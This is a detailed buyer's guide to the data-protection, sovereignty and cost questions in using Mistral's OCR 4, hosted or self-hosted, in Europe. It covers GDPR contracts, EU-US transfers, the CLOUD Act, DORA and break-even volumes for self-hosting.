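Mistral's half-price batch mode runs only on its global service, where Mistral doesn't guarantee which country it will process a document in. European law allows this for most business paperwork, as long as the contracts are in order. Banks, hospitals and public bodies have further duties, and many companies have internal policies stricter than the law. A company that mistakes its own preference for a legal duty may give up the batch price or buy servers it doesn't need.

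### Personal data on an ordinary invoice

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about any identifiable person. Delcourt's invoice may well contain such personal data, for example a salesperson's name. If the supplier were a sole trader, the bank account would also be personal data. The furniture maker decides what to do with the invoice, so it is the "controller". Mistral is a "processor" because it reads the invoice on the furniture maker's behalf.

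Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and the two must have a written contract. The contract must state what types of data the processor handles and limit the processor to the controller's documented instructions. It must also cover security, audits, deletion and the use of subcontractors (subprocessors).

The March version of Mistral AI's standard terms, the *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), gave customers ten days to object to a new subprocessor on data protection grounds. If the two sides couldn't agree, Mistral could end the contract or withdraw the affected product. The addendum listed "None" under special categories of data, the GDPR's term for sensitive details such as health, religion and union membership.

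"None" is wrong for any customer who sends sick notes, and often wrong for those who send payslips, which can show union dues. These customers should ask Mistral to correct the description. A newer version of the terms took effect on 27 July 2026. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) described mainly a new table of contents and section headings, and rated the change as neutral for customers. The March terms therefore probably still apply, but buyers should read the current text.

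The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, but doesn't ban them. A company may send data to a country whose data protection the European Commission has declared adequate, such as Switzerland or Japan. For other countries it usually relies on standard contractual clauses, which the Commission wrote, and has to check whether local law would undermine the clauses. Customers who accepted Mistral's March terms authorised it in advance to use both routes.

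### Transfers to the United States

Since July 2023, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework has allowed European companies to send personal data to participating American organisations without using the standard clauses. More than 3,700 organisations had joined by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

The framework is in force, but the EU's Court of Justice annulled both of its predecessors because of American surveillance law and the lack of legal remedies. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the current version. *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis* (Wery, 2025) reports that the court upheld it in September 2025. Latombe appealed, and the Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026. Microsoft has joined the case on the Commission's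 side, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026).

A second threat is the US Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the framework against companies. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by the campaign group noyb, argues that the ruling destroys the independent oversight required by EU treaty law. It counts 259 references to the FTC in the European Commission's decision. The European Data Protection Board has asked for a review.

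Duball reported that Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official who works on data flows, told the IAPP Europe Congress, a privacy conference, that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework and does not affect the standard clauses. That is reassuring about *Slaughter* but much less so about Latombe's case, which challenges bulk collection by American intelligence agencies and the court that hears complaints about it. When the Court of Justice annulled the previous framework in 2020, it also told companies using the clauses to assess American surveillance law for themselves. A similar judgment could make it harder to transfer data under either the framework or the clauses.

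The sensible precaution for a buyer is a contract that falls back on standard clauses if the framework fails. Processing documents in Europe avoids most of the problem.

### Extra duties for banks, hospitals and public bodies

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other EU financial firms since January 2025. Firms may outsource technology but remain fully responsible for the result, and they must keep a register of their technology contracts. Under Article 30, each contract must name the regions or countries where the supplier provides the service and processes data, and must require the supplier to notify the firm before changing any of them.

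Mistral's global endpoint is hard to reconcile with that because Mistral doesn't commit to any location for it. A bank could try to negotiate a list of countries, but starting with the EU endpoint is easier.

DORA sets stricter terms for services that support a critical or important function. The bank decides which functions qualify, and opening accounts is more likely to qualify than searching old newsletters. For functions that qualify, the bank needs unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and a tested plan for leaving. Mistral's March terms fell short of this because they allowed only one on-site audit a year, at 90 days' notice, by a jointly chosen auditor paid by the customer. The one-day notice for OCR 4.0's retirement would also be hard to explain to a supervisor. A bank using Mistral for these functions therefore needs to negotiate its terms, wherever the servers are.

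French law has a separate rule for health data collected in the course of care. A company that hosts such data for a hospital or doctor must have a certificate known as HDS. The current version requires the company to store the data in the EEA and disclose any access from outside it. American-owned companies can qualify, and Amazon and Microsoft both have the certificate. A hospital that keeps its records on its own servers doesn't need one. It is debatable whether an OCR service that immediately deletes each page counts as a host, so a hospital should settle that with its lawyers before sending patient files to an uncertified service.

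SecNumCloud is much stricter. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards this qualification to cloud services that meet both technical and legal conditions. To limit exposure to foreign law, version 3.2 requires a head office in the EU and limits non-European shareholders to 24% individually and 39% together. French government policy, backed by a law of May 2024, requires comparable protection when state bodies put particularly sensitive data in a commercial cloud. No general law requires private companies to use SecNumCloud.

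Professional secrecy can also limit the choice. Under section 203 of the German criminal code, lawyers, doctors and tax advisers commit a crime if they disclose clients' secrets without authority, but they may use outside suppliers if they bind them to secrecy. Gosign, a consultancy that sets up AI for such firms, points out that secrecy matters more for OCR than for most AI services because OCR handles complete files instead of extracts. Gosign buys Mistral OCR through Google's cloud, under a secrecy agreement that covers other companies' models. The law therefore doesn't exclude a hosted service run by an American company.

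### Europe's planned sovereignty rules

Digital sovereignty requires more than a European location. In October 2025 the European Commission published a framework for its own cloud purchases. The framework scores suppliers on eight objectives, including ownership, exposure to foreign law and control of the supply chain. It affects companies that bid for those contracts but places no requirements on private buyers of OCR.

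The Commission wants to extend the idea to public purchasing across the EU. It proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, and the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing updated on 18 November, still treats it as a proposal. It would create four assurance levels, summarised in Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*:

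| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure in the EU |
| 2 | Demonstrated independence from non-EU countries |
| 3 | EU ownership, control and personnel criteria |
| 4 | Full control of the supply chain, with no interference from outside the EU |

Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reported that no American provider could legally meet these standards. This claim looks too broad, because an American company with data centres in Europe should be able to reach level 1. It is more plausible for the higher levels.

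Private companies would be affected later, if at all. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), "essential entities" under EU cybersecurity law, which include large energy, transport and health organisations, could carry out similar risk assessments of their cloud suppliers. The Commission could later make these assessments compulsory in certain sectors.

Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expects the text to preserve the status quo even in the public sector, partly because it treats dependence on foreign suppliers as an information security risk. Non-European suppliers, by contrast, call the proposal discriminatory. Parliament and the member states can still rewrite it, so a company buying OCR in December 2026 has no reason to pay for a particular level. A public authority signing a contract for several years should keep the right to move.

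### The CLOUD Act and American-run data centres

The sovereignty debate often centers on the US CLOUD Act. In 2013 US prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and Microsoft argued that an American warrant didn't apply there. Congress settled the matter in 2018 by passing the act, under which a communications or cloud provider subject to US jurisdiction must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if it stores the data abroad.

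Whether an American court can order the disclosure of data depends on who controls it. If an American company can retrieve data from a data centre it runs near Paris, the court can order it to do so. Using a local subsidiary doesn't necessarily prevent this if the parent company can in practice get the data. Anton Carniaux of Microsoft France told a French Senate inquiry in June 2025 that he couldn't guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French data without France's consent. He added that this had never happened.

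The law is narrower than its reputation suggests. It covers criminal investigations, and prosecutors normally need a judge's warrant to get the content of stored files. It gives them no right to browse a cloud company's servers. The company can challenge an order, although the Act provides a special procedure for this only where the country involved has an agreement with the United States.

Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court order doesn't justify handing over personal data unless an international agreement supports it or the GDPR offers another ground. A cloud company that receives such an order may therefore have to break either the GDPR or the foreign law, and its European customer may never find out whether it handed over the data.

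Encryption helps less with OCR than with storage. A company can store an encrypted archive with an American provider and keep the key to itself, but a model can't read an encrypted page, so whoever runs the model has to handle the document in readable form, at least briefly.

Choosing a French supplier reduces exposure to US law but does not end it. US courts can claim jurisdiction over foreign companies that do enough business in the country, and Mistral serves American customers from American data centres. Using a subprocessor that is subject to US law can also expose the data. *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA* (Schneider, 2025) reports that Mistral extended its processing on Google's cloud from Ireland to the United States in February 2025. Mistral also stopped promising notice of such changes and committed only to announcing when it added or replaced a subprocessor. A buyer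 worried about the CLOUD Act should therefore check the subprocessor list on Mistral's Trust Center to see who owns the machines that run its service.

How much this matters depends on the documents. An American prosecutor is unlikely to want Delcourt's invoice for cardboard boxes, but might want a defence supplier's drawings or the files of a company under investigation in New York.

### Do regulated firms have to self-host?

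European law generally allows organisations to send documents to an outside processor. The GDPR permits outside processors, DORA regulates outsourcing in detail, and French health law provides for the certification of external hosts. In November 2025, European financial supervisors placed the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft under direct oversight, which they would have had little reason to do if banks were forbidden to use them.

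In the launch post, Mistral AI offers self-hosting as an option for organisations with strict privacy requirements. *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) reports that most of Mistral's customers already run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments. These cloud environments include space rented from Amazon or Microsoft.

Some documents have to stay in-house or in a specially approved system. Classified government papers are the clearest example, and a client can demand the same in a contract. A bank's board can also decide that no customer file may pass through a system within reach of an American court. That is legitimate, but the project team should record it as a policy so that someone can reconsider it when the cost becomes clear.

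| Requirement | Status for a private company in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Written contract with a processor | Legal duty if the documents contain personal data |
| Lawful basis for transfers outside the EEA | Legal duty if the documents contain personal data |
| Naming the countries of processing | Legal duty for financial firms |
| HDS-certified host | Legal duty for anyone hosting French patient records for others |
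| Processing only in the EU | Usually policy, sometimes a contract term |
| No exposure to the CLOUD Act | Usually policy, sometimes a contract term |
| SecNumCloud | Policy, unless a public customer demands it |
| Self-hosting | Policy, except for classified papers and similar cases |

### Mistral's global and EU endpoints

The usual address for sending documents to Mistral's hosted service is `api.mistral.ai`, the global endpoint. In its August 2026 documentation, Mistral doesn't commit to any location for requests sent there, so customers can't rely on their documents staying in Europe. An older Mistral help page that places the company's servers in Sweden is out of date.

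The EU endpoint, `api.eu.mistral.ai`, costs 10% more and uses several data centres in EU and EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). The GDPR allows this because the first three EFTA countries belong to the EEA and Switzerland has an adequacy decision. However, using the endpoint could breach a contract that requires processing "in the EU", and Switzerland is outside the area in which French health data must stay.

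The guarantee has other gaps:

- It covers the processing of requests. Mistral may handle account settings, API keys, billing and usage records elsewhere. These reveal something about the customer's staff and volumes but shouldn't include the text of an invoice.
- Mistral's August announcement allows limited transfers to subprocessors outside the chosen region and refers to the Trust Center for details. The reseller Opper goes further and lists data on the EU route as staying in the EU. Mistral's own wording is the safer guide.
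- Batch processing and the Files API, which stores uploaded documents, don't work on the regional endpoints. If a job depends on an unsupported feature, the regional guarantee doesn't apply to that job.

Mistral's documentation still listed these limits on 1 September, so a customer can't combine the $2 batch price with guaranteed EU processing on Mistral's own service. Processing an archive of ten million pages would cost $20,000 in batch mode or $44,000 on the EU endpoint. A customer could reduce the extra cost by sending only documents without personal or confidential data through the global batch service and the rest through the EU endpoint.

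The missing Files API is a smaller problem because Mistral AI also accepts a PDF as a link or as encoded text inside the request. The link has to be publicly accessible, so confidential documents such as payslips should be sent as encoded text. Encoding makes a file about a third larger.

Mistral's documentation doesn't say whether the EU endpoint serves OCR. It says that the available models vary by region and that customers can list them with the `models.list` command. Opper sells OCR 4.1 on a route it labels as Mistral's EU service, which is good evidence that the endpoint serves the model. It's worth running the command, which takes a minute, before signing a contract.

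Document AI needs a separate check, because the guarantee is of little use if Mistral Small 4 fills in the fields elsewhere. Opper's listing covers only OCR. A buyer should ask Mistral for written confirmation that annotations run in the region. Without it, the buyer can send the OCR text to a language model on the EU endpoint, if the endpoint serves one.

A programmer can also undo the choice accidentally by forgetting to specify the region. Requests then go to the global endpoint and still return normal results. Mistral recommends logging the endpoint, model, time and request identifier for every regional request. Blocking the global address in the company's firewall would prevent the mistake.

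### Zero data retention

A regional endpoint determines where Mistral processes a document. Zero data retention is a separate control, and a customer can have either one without the other. With zero data retention, Mistral stores the document and the transcript only for as long as it needs to produce the answer.

Mistral AI's *Zero data retention* lists OCR among the covered services. Pay-as-you-go customers must request zero data retention and explain why they need it, and Mistral can refuse. Once Mistral approves the request, the setting appears in the customer's privacy panel.

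Mistral AI's help page *Can I activate Zero Data Retention (ZDR)?* gives a different account, in which plain OCR has zero data retention by default but annotations and questions about documents don't. The two accounts can't both be fully right, so it is prudent to request zero data retention and treat it as inactive until it appears in the panel. Anyone using Document AI should also ask whether the approval covers annotations, because the filled-in fields are often more sensitive than the page they came from.

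Zero retention doesn't cover batch files, the Files API or Libraries, because they have to store documents to work. Batch mode is unsuitable for a company that requires either EU processing or zero retention. Deleting the files after each job reduces how long they are stored, but they are still retained for a time.

Preview models are also excluded from zero retention. If the same exclusion applied in the summer, customers using an alias lost zero retention when Mistral switched them to the preview of OCR 4.1, even though they had changed nothing. Using an exact version identifier would prevent this from happening again.

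Zero retention also weakens the CLOUD Act argument. A supplier that has kept no documents has none to hand over in response to an order for stored ones. An order could still require it to capture future documents, but that is a more intrusive demand with its own legal hurdles.

Mistral's March terms allowed it to train models on customers' data unless the customer had opted out or was using a product that excludes training by default. Opper lists both of its routes for OCR 4.1 as not using customers' data for training. Customers who buy directly from Mistral should check the training setting in their accounts.

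### Amazon, Microsoft, Snowflake and French clouds

Companies can also buy OCR 4 from a cloud provider, which runs the machines. Under Mistral's March terms, Mistral then handles personal data only to provide support. The contract is different from the one for buying directly from Mistral, and the documents are often processed in a different place.

| Service | Who runs the machines | Where | Who can access documents | Reach of US orders |
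|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, global | Mistral and its subprocessors | No commitment | Mistral and its subprocessors | Possible |
| Mistral, EU endpoint | Mistral and its subprocessors | EU and EFTA | Mistral and its subprocessors | Less likely, but depends on the subprocessors |
| Amazon SageMaker | Amazon | Region chosen by the customer | Amazon, as operator | Direct |
| Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Depends on the deployment type | Microsoft, as operator | Direct |
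| Snowflake, once available | Snowflake, on another company's cloud | Depends on the account and its settings | Snowflake and the underlying cloud, as operators | Direct |
| French sovereign cloud | The French host | EU | The host | Remote |

"Access" here means technical ability. Amazon and Microsoft use contracts and internal controls to limit what their staff may look at, and routinely reading customers' invoices would be a serious breach.

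SageMaker, Amazon's service for running AI models, normally sets up a model on machines that the customer rents in a region of their choice, such as Paris or Frankfurt. Hosting in Frankfurt provides data residency, but it doesn't remove the CLOUD Act problem, because Amazon is an American company. Buyers should check whether their preferred region offers OCR 4, and which version.

Microsoft's Foundry catalogue lists OCR 4.0 as "Direct from Azure". According to *mistral-document-ai-2512*, Microsoft's page for an earlier model, this label means that Microsoft manages the model and sells it under a single licence. The OCR 4.0 page gives no processing region. Azure's deployment types range from global, which can use data centres anywhere in the world, to those tied to a region or to the EU. A company that picks the global type by default may be less sure where its documents are processed than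 if it used Mistral's EU endpoint.

Microsoft and Mistral expanded their partnership in July 2026, and Telecompaper's *Microsoft cements AI infrastructure alliance with Mistral in multibillion-dollar deal* reported that customers would also be able to run Mistral's models in fully "disconnected" environments, without any connection to Microsoft's cloud. This could remove Microsoft's access to documents, and therefore most of the concern about the CLOUD Act. The announcement on PR Newswire, *Microsoft与Mistral扩大战略合作，为企业及受监管行业提供可控的前沿AI*, lists OCR 4 among its keywords, but that is not enough to establish that the offline option includes it.

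Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Microsoft to fund Mistral’s European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that, under the same deal, Microsoft funds Mistral's European computing capacity without taking new shares. Paying for a data centre doesn't by itself give Microsoft control of the documents that other customers send there. The CLOUD Act concern would be stronger if Microsoft operated the machines.

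When Mistral launched OCR 4 in June, it listed availability on Snowflake, an American data company's platform, as "coming soon". Buyers should treat that option as unavailable until Snowflake's own documentation names the model. It would mainly suit companies that already keep their data on Snowflake. Google isn't an obvious alternative either. A version of Google Cloud's *Mistral AI models* page from before the June launch listed the May 2025 OCR model, which Mistral has since retired from its own service.

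A French sovereign cloud would answer most of the legal objections. OUTSCALE's *AI Studio and Le Chat Enterprise* offers Mistral models on infrastructure with both SecNumCloud 3.2 qualification and an HDS certificate. It lists Mistral Small, Mistral Large and the coding model Codestral, but no OCR model. A hospital or ministry would have to ask OUTSCALE to add OCR 4, or rent machines there and run Mistral's container itself. In either case, it should check that the certificates cover the exact service it buys.

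### Which option suits which documents

| Documents | Suitable place | What to confirm first |
|---|---|---|
| Published reports, manuals, old catalogues | Mistral's global endpoint, in batch mode | No personal data or trade secrets |
| Supplier invoices | Global endpoint, or EU endpoint if policy requires it | Processor contract and transfer terms |
| Payslips, sick notes, personnel files | EU endpoint with zero data retention | Special categories in the contract; retention for annotations |
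| Bank customers' files | EU endpoint, or an EU region at Amazon or Microsoft | DORA terms on location, audits and exit |
| German lawyers' and tax advisers' client files | EU service whose operator has accepted professional secrecy | The undertaking covers the OCR model |
| French patient records | HDS-certified host, or the hospital's own servers | The certificate covers the OCR service |
| Sensitive French state records | SecNumCloud service, or the state's own servers | OCR 4 runs inside the qualified service |
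| Files that must stay beyond the reach of US orders | Own servers, or a European host without an American parent | Subprocessors and remote support |
| Classified papers | Systems approved for that classification | The responsible authority's permission |

Mail rarely arrives sorted into these categories. One scanned stack may contain invoices, a sick note and a letter from a lawyer. Software can't reliably tell them apart until a model has read them, and the company has to choose an endpoint before then. Companies therefore have to sort documents by where they come in, for example with separate mailboxes for suppliers and staff, or handle the whole stack under the rules for its most sensitive page.

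Processing the furniture maker's 2,000 pages a month with Document AI costs $10 on the global endpoint and should cost $11 on the EU one. The EU endpoint avoids most of the transfer questions for an extra dollar a month, so it is the sensible default once Mistral has confirmed that Document AI works there.

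## Running the model on your own servers

A hospital can keep patient files in its own data centre by running OCR 4 itself. Mistral has published the legal terms for self-hosting but almost nothing about the technology. In the June launch post, it gave no licence price, hardware requirement, model size or processing speed. On 23 November, Mistral's public documentation index still listed no page about the OCR container. A buyer has to get these details from the sales team, preferably in writing.

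### Signing the contract

An enterprise customer negotiates an order form with Mistral. *Additional Terms for Use of Mistral AI Products on Customer Infrastructure* (Mistral AI, 2026) lists seats, pages and nodes (servers) as examples of what the form may limit. A limit on servers keeps the bill fixed until the customer adds another server, while a limit on pages could raise it as volume grows, even though the customer supplies the hardware. Customers with any such limit must count their use and email the total to Mistral every quarter.

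The buyer should also check whether the order covers only the OCR container or Mistral's whole platform. Mistral AI's *AI Studio* describes a self-hosted version of the platform, which is a larger installation and presumably costs more.

Mistral may audit a self-hosting customer once a year with ten business days' notice, and the customer must give the auditor access to its premises and computer systems. This is awkward for a hospital that chose self-hosting to keep outsiders away from patient files. The terms don't exclude confidential documents from the audit, so the order form should restrict the auditor to licence records and page counts. Mistral has accepted softer conditions for customers who self-host through a reseller. Its *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) give them 30 business days' notice and an independent auditor bound by confidentiality.

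The customer carries most of the technical risk. Mistral only recommends how to configure the servers, and the customer alone must fix any problem with the servers. ConductAtlas quotes the commercial terms of 25 September, under which Mistral provides its products "as is", gives no refunds and limits its liability to the previous 12 months' fees. A company that finds the model too slow on its servers after signing may not get its money back. Companies should therefore insist on a trial before they sign, which they can run on rented hardware with non-sensitive documents.

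### Receiving the container

Mistral hasn't published instructions for downloading or starting the container. *Reference Architecture*, a guide by the French cloud company OVHcloud, explains how to deploy Mistral Large, an older commercial model. The customer creates storage for the model and retrieves licence information from Mistral's online console. Datalab, a competing OCR supplier, publishes instructions for its own container. Customers receive a key to download it, then run a script to start it, and some also need a licence key. Mistral's procedure may be similar.

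Mistral announced self-hosting for OCR 4.0 in June and hasn't said whether the container now holds OCR 4.1, so buyers should ask which version they will get. With OCR 4.0, the furniture maker would have to use word scores instead of the block scores that showed Delcourt's total was misread.

If the container accepts the same requests and returns the same JSON as the hosted service, a company can develop its software against the hosted service with test documents, then switch to its own server by changing little more than the address.

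The container includes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Mistral treats these as highly confidential, and a self-hosting customer must tell it immediately about any suspected leak. Under the partner terms, Mistral watermarks the copies it supplies so that it can trace them, and says the watermarks give it no access to customers' data.

### What the single container leaves out

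Mistral packages OCR 4 as a "single container", which doesn't indicate what hardware the model needs. One container can use a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, or all eight in a large server. Mistral also calls OCR 4 "compact", which suggests modest requirements, but it gives no memory figure. By contrast, NVIDIA lists supported hardware and approximate memory needs for its OCR container. Before buying a server, a customer needs Mistral to name a supported GPU and say how many pages per second OCR 4 can read on it.

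The single container appears to cover only the reading step. In the launch post, Mistral lists self-hosting as a reason to use plain OCR but doesn't mention it under Document AI. To fill in the fields from Delcourt's page, the furniture maker would have to run a second model, such as Mistral Small 4, which Document AI uses.

Mistral Small 4 has open weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so it adds no licence fee, but it needs a lot of extra hardware. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Small 4* (2026), the model has 119 billion parameters (learned numbers) but uses only about 6 billion for each token. This saves computing time but not memory, because the server must keep every parameter loaded in case the next token needs it. vLLM is a widely used program for serving models, and its guide, *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, describes a format that takes about one byte per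 parameter. In that format, the weights take up about 119 GB, more than the 80 GB on one NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre GPU.

Mistral AI's stated minimum for running the model is four H100 GPUs, two of the larger H200s or one DGX B200 server. Thunder Compute, which rents out GPUs, offers a cheaper setup with two older A100s for $2.18 an hour and advises limiting each request to about 32,000 tokens. That is plenty for an invoice but may be too little for a long contract. NVIDIA's *Mistral Small 4 119B A6B* mentions a 4-bit version, which should need roughly half the memory but has to be tested for lost accuracy.

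A self-hosting company can use a different second model from Mistral's. Copying seven fields from clean text is fairly easy, so a much smaller open model that fits on one GPU might do it well enough. Whichever model it chooses, the company has to write the software that passes the text and the schema to the second model, checks the answer and retries after a failure.

### Can it run without an outside connection?

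Mistral hasn't said publicly whether the OCR container can run air-gapped, with no connection to any outside network. Mistral promises in its launch post that document data stays in the customer's environment, but a container could meet that condition and still connect to Mistral to check its licence or report a page count.

The contract terms don't make clear whether the container sends usage data to Mistral. Customers have to email their page counts, which suggests the container doesn't send them automatically. However, the March terms include a "Usage Data" clause that wasn't in the self-hosting terms of Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025). It lets Mistral compile anonymised or aggregated statistics from usage events, performance and billing, and gives Mistral ownership of them. The clause covers all self-hosted Mistral products and doesn't explain how the company collects the data.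 For OCR, the emailed reports may be the only source.

In *Is le Chat Enterprise only SaaS*, Mistral AI promises that all data and processing stay inside the customer's infrastructure when its chat product is self-hosted, but buyers can't assume that this applies to OCR. Datalab offers both licence-key containers and fully air-gapped ones, so buyers can't tell from the word "self-hosted" alone whether a product is fully air-gapped.

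The customer can test whether the container needs an outside connection during the trial by blocking all outgoing traffic and recording every connection it attempts. The test should last several weeks and include a restart, because some programs check their licence only when they start or once a month. The customer should also ask what happens when the licence expires, since an expired key could stop invoice processing.

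If the container passes, the customer can put it on a part of the network with no route to the internet and let only its own document software send requests to the container. Staff can then bring in new versions as files, after scanning them for malware. If the container needs to contact Mistral, the firewall can allow that one address. The contract should then list exactly what the container sends, and bar it from sending file names or error messages that quote a document.

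### Connecting the document stores

The container reads pages that other software sends it. To process invoices, the company needs a program that collects scans from a mailbox or archive, submits them, stores the results and marks each file as finished. It also needs a queue so that 50,000 pages arriving at the end of the month don't overload the server.

For searchable archives, Mistral offers Search Toolkit, an open-source framework that takes OCR 4's output. Its documentation covers loading files and storing the processed text in databases such as PostgreSQL, which the customer can run itself. The toolkit also works with Mistral Search Index, which requires "no database to operate". Mistral probably runs the database for that option, so choosing it could send Mistral the text of every document the customer processes on its own servers.

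Mistral Workflows carries a similar risk. Customers can run the worker programs on their own servers, but Mistral still coordinates them. The documentation describes encrypting each step's inputs and outputs before they leave the customer's machine, which implies that they do leave. A company that self-hosts for control should encrypt this data with its own key, pass only document numbers between steps, or use a different tool.

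Transcripts also need the same access restrictions as the original files. For example, if only the personnel department can open a payslip, no one else should be able to search its transcript. OCR 4 has no information about who may read a page, so the connecting software has to copy the permissions from the original file to the transcript.

### Monitoring, updates and support

Mistral hasn't published what performance or error data the container provides. At a minimum, staff need to see how many documents are waiting, how many pages the server reads per minute, how many requests fail and how many pages go to clerks. A sudden rise in pages sent to clerks might mean a scanner is dirty or a supplier has changed its invoice layout.

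Self-hosting gives the customer much more control over which version it runs. A container stays the same until someone replaces it, so a company could have kept using OCR 4.0 after Mistral withdrew it from the hosted service, if its contract allowed it. Staff can test a new version beside the old one on a few hundred known documents before switching, and switch back if the results get worse.

That control lasts only as long as the licence. For customers who buy through a reseller, Mistral AI promises six months' notice before it discontinues a product. But the terms end automatically if Mistral's agreement with the reseller ends, and the customer then has seven days to destroy every copy. A hospital could therefore lose its OCR model because of a dispute between Mistral and the reseller. It should negotiate more time to keep using the model while it moves to another one.

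Changes to the legal terms can also limit access to updates. Under the March terms, a customer harmed by a change could keep the old terms for up to 12 months, but couldn't use features or products introduced after the change, possibly including a new OCR version. According to ConductAtlas, Mistral removed a similar right to object from its general commercial terms in September, so buyers should check whether the right still applies to self-hosting.

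The customer can install security patches for the operating system and the GPU driver, but probably depends on Mistral to patch the software inside the container. This software opens PDFs from strangers, and attackers have often exploited faults in programs that read PDFs. By late November, Mistral had published three security advisories, none of which named the OCR container. Mistral may have had nothing to announce, or it may warn enterprise customers privately. The contract should set a deadline for fixing serious faults.

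The partner terms also prohibit vulnerability and penetration testing of Mistral's products. Banks and hospitals often have to test their systems this way, so anyone buying on those terms needs a written exception.

Mistral offers enterprise support for self-hosted models but has published no response times for OCR 4. Documents can also leave the company through support requests, because the easiest way to explain a failure is to send Mistral the page that caused it. It is safer for staff to recreate the fault with an invented document, or to black out sensitive details before sending the page.

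### When Mistral's hosted service fails

Mistral's OCR models began returning intermittent errors and slow responses at 15:52 UTC on 16 November 2026. In a status notice at 16:57, copied by the tracking site outages.live, Mistral named both OCR 3 and OCR 4.1 and said it was still investigating. The problems lasted at least 71 minutes. Switching to the older model on the same service would not have been a reliable workaround.

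Earlier disturbances were shorter. On Mistral's status page, *OCR API Degraded* records one of almost 13 minutes on 18 May, and a second notice records one of just over 12 minutes on 23 May. Outages.live counted 25 incidents across all of Mistral's products in the 90 days to 16 November, with a median length of 36 minutes. One in October affected Mistral Small 4. Document AI relies on that model too, so it can fail even when the OCR model is working.

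A self-hosted container keeps running through such an incident, unless it has to contact Mistral. But it can still fail for other reasons, and a company with one server and one engineer may recover more slowly than Mistral does. If a GPU breaks on Friday evening, the server could be down until a replacement arrives. A second server reduces this risk but costs almost as much as the first.

Most back offices don't need self-hosting to survive an hour's outage, because they can process their invoices later. A company that can't wait could arrange a second hosted service from Amazon or Microsoft, after testing the version that service offers. A reseller isn't necessarily a backup, since Opper, for example, can only send OCR 4.1 requests to Mistral.

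A self-hosting company can also use Mistral's hosted service as a backup, but only for documents that are allowed to leave the site. It should decide in advance which documents those are, because staff under pressure might otherwise send everything.

### How many pages make it cheaper?

The break-even volume is the number of pages at which self-hosting costs the same as the hosted service:

**Pages per month = fixed monthly cost ÷ hosted price per page**

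If self-hosting costs $10,000 a month, it is cheaper than the standard price of $4 per 1,000 pages above 2.5 million pages a month, and cheaper than the $2 batch price above 5 million. This assumes that the company's servers can handle that volume and that an additional page costs nothing.

The estimate in the table below uses a server price from CraftRigs, a hardware site, which puts a machine with two H100s at $55,000 to $70,000. This is a rough figure from a weak source. Spread over three years, a $63,000 machine costs $1,750 a month. The estimate allows one machine for OCR and two more for Mistral Small 4, which needs at least four H100s. Everything else in the table is an assumption, including the $60,000 annual licence.

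| Monthly cost | OCR only | OCR and field extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $1,750 | $5,250 |
| Electricity, space and network | $400 | $1,200 |
| Half of an engineer's time | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Licence | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| **Total** | **$12,150** | **$16,450** |

These totals give the following break-even volumes. The EU prices are the ones inferred from resale prices.

| Hosted service replaced | Price per 1,000 pages | Break-even pages per month |
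|---|---|---|
| OCR, batch | $2.00 | 6.1 million |
| OCR, standard | $4.00 | 3.0 million |
| OCR, EU processing | $4.40 | 2.8 million |
| Document AI, standard | $5.00 | 3.3 million |
| Document AI, EU processing | $5.50 | 3.0 million |

The licence cost is the largest unknown. Every $1,000 a month added to the fixed cost raises the break-even point against the $4 price by 250,000 pages a month. Even with a free licence, the OCR-only system would have to process 1.8 million pages a month to match that price, because the server and the engineer still cost $7,150 a month.

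If Mistral charges for the licence by the page, the company has to subtract that fee from the hosted price before calculating the break-even volume. With a fee of $1 per 1,000 pages and no fixed licence cost, self-hosting breaks even at 2.4 million pages against the $4 price and 7.2 million against the batch price. With a fee of $2, self-hosting could never be cheaper than batch processing.

Idle time raises the cost per page further. An OCR server that reads two pages a second could process 5.2 million pages in a 30-day month if it ran day and night, at $2.34 per 1,000. If it ran only eight hours a day on 22 working days, it would process 1.27 million pages at $9.59 per 1,000, more than twice the hosted price of $4. To match the hosted price on that schedule, it would have to read almost five pages a second.

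At batch prices, the break-even in the table is 6.1 million pages. A server that can process at most 5.2 million can't reach that, so the company would need a second one, which would raise the break-even to about 7.2 million. The model's speed, which Mistral hasn't published, therefore matters as much as the licence price.

Self-hosting can therefore save money for a company with several million pages a month and enough work to keep its servers busy. The threshold is lower for a company that already has idle GPUs and staff to manage them. If the licence were its only new expense, it would break even with the $4 price at 1.25 million pages a month. A large archive that needs to be read only once is a poor reason to self-host, because processing ten million pages on the EU endpoint costs $44,000, less than the assumed licence for one year.

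Below these volumes, only control can justify the expense of self-hosting. The company with a million pages a month would pay $12,150 to read them on its own server and $4,400 on the EU endpoint, a difference of $93,000 a year. A hospital with 200,000 pages a month would pay about $61 per 1,000 on its own server. It may accept that price if no certified host offers OCR 4, but it should first find out how many of those pages contain patient data.

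## Testing accuracy before buying

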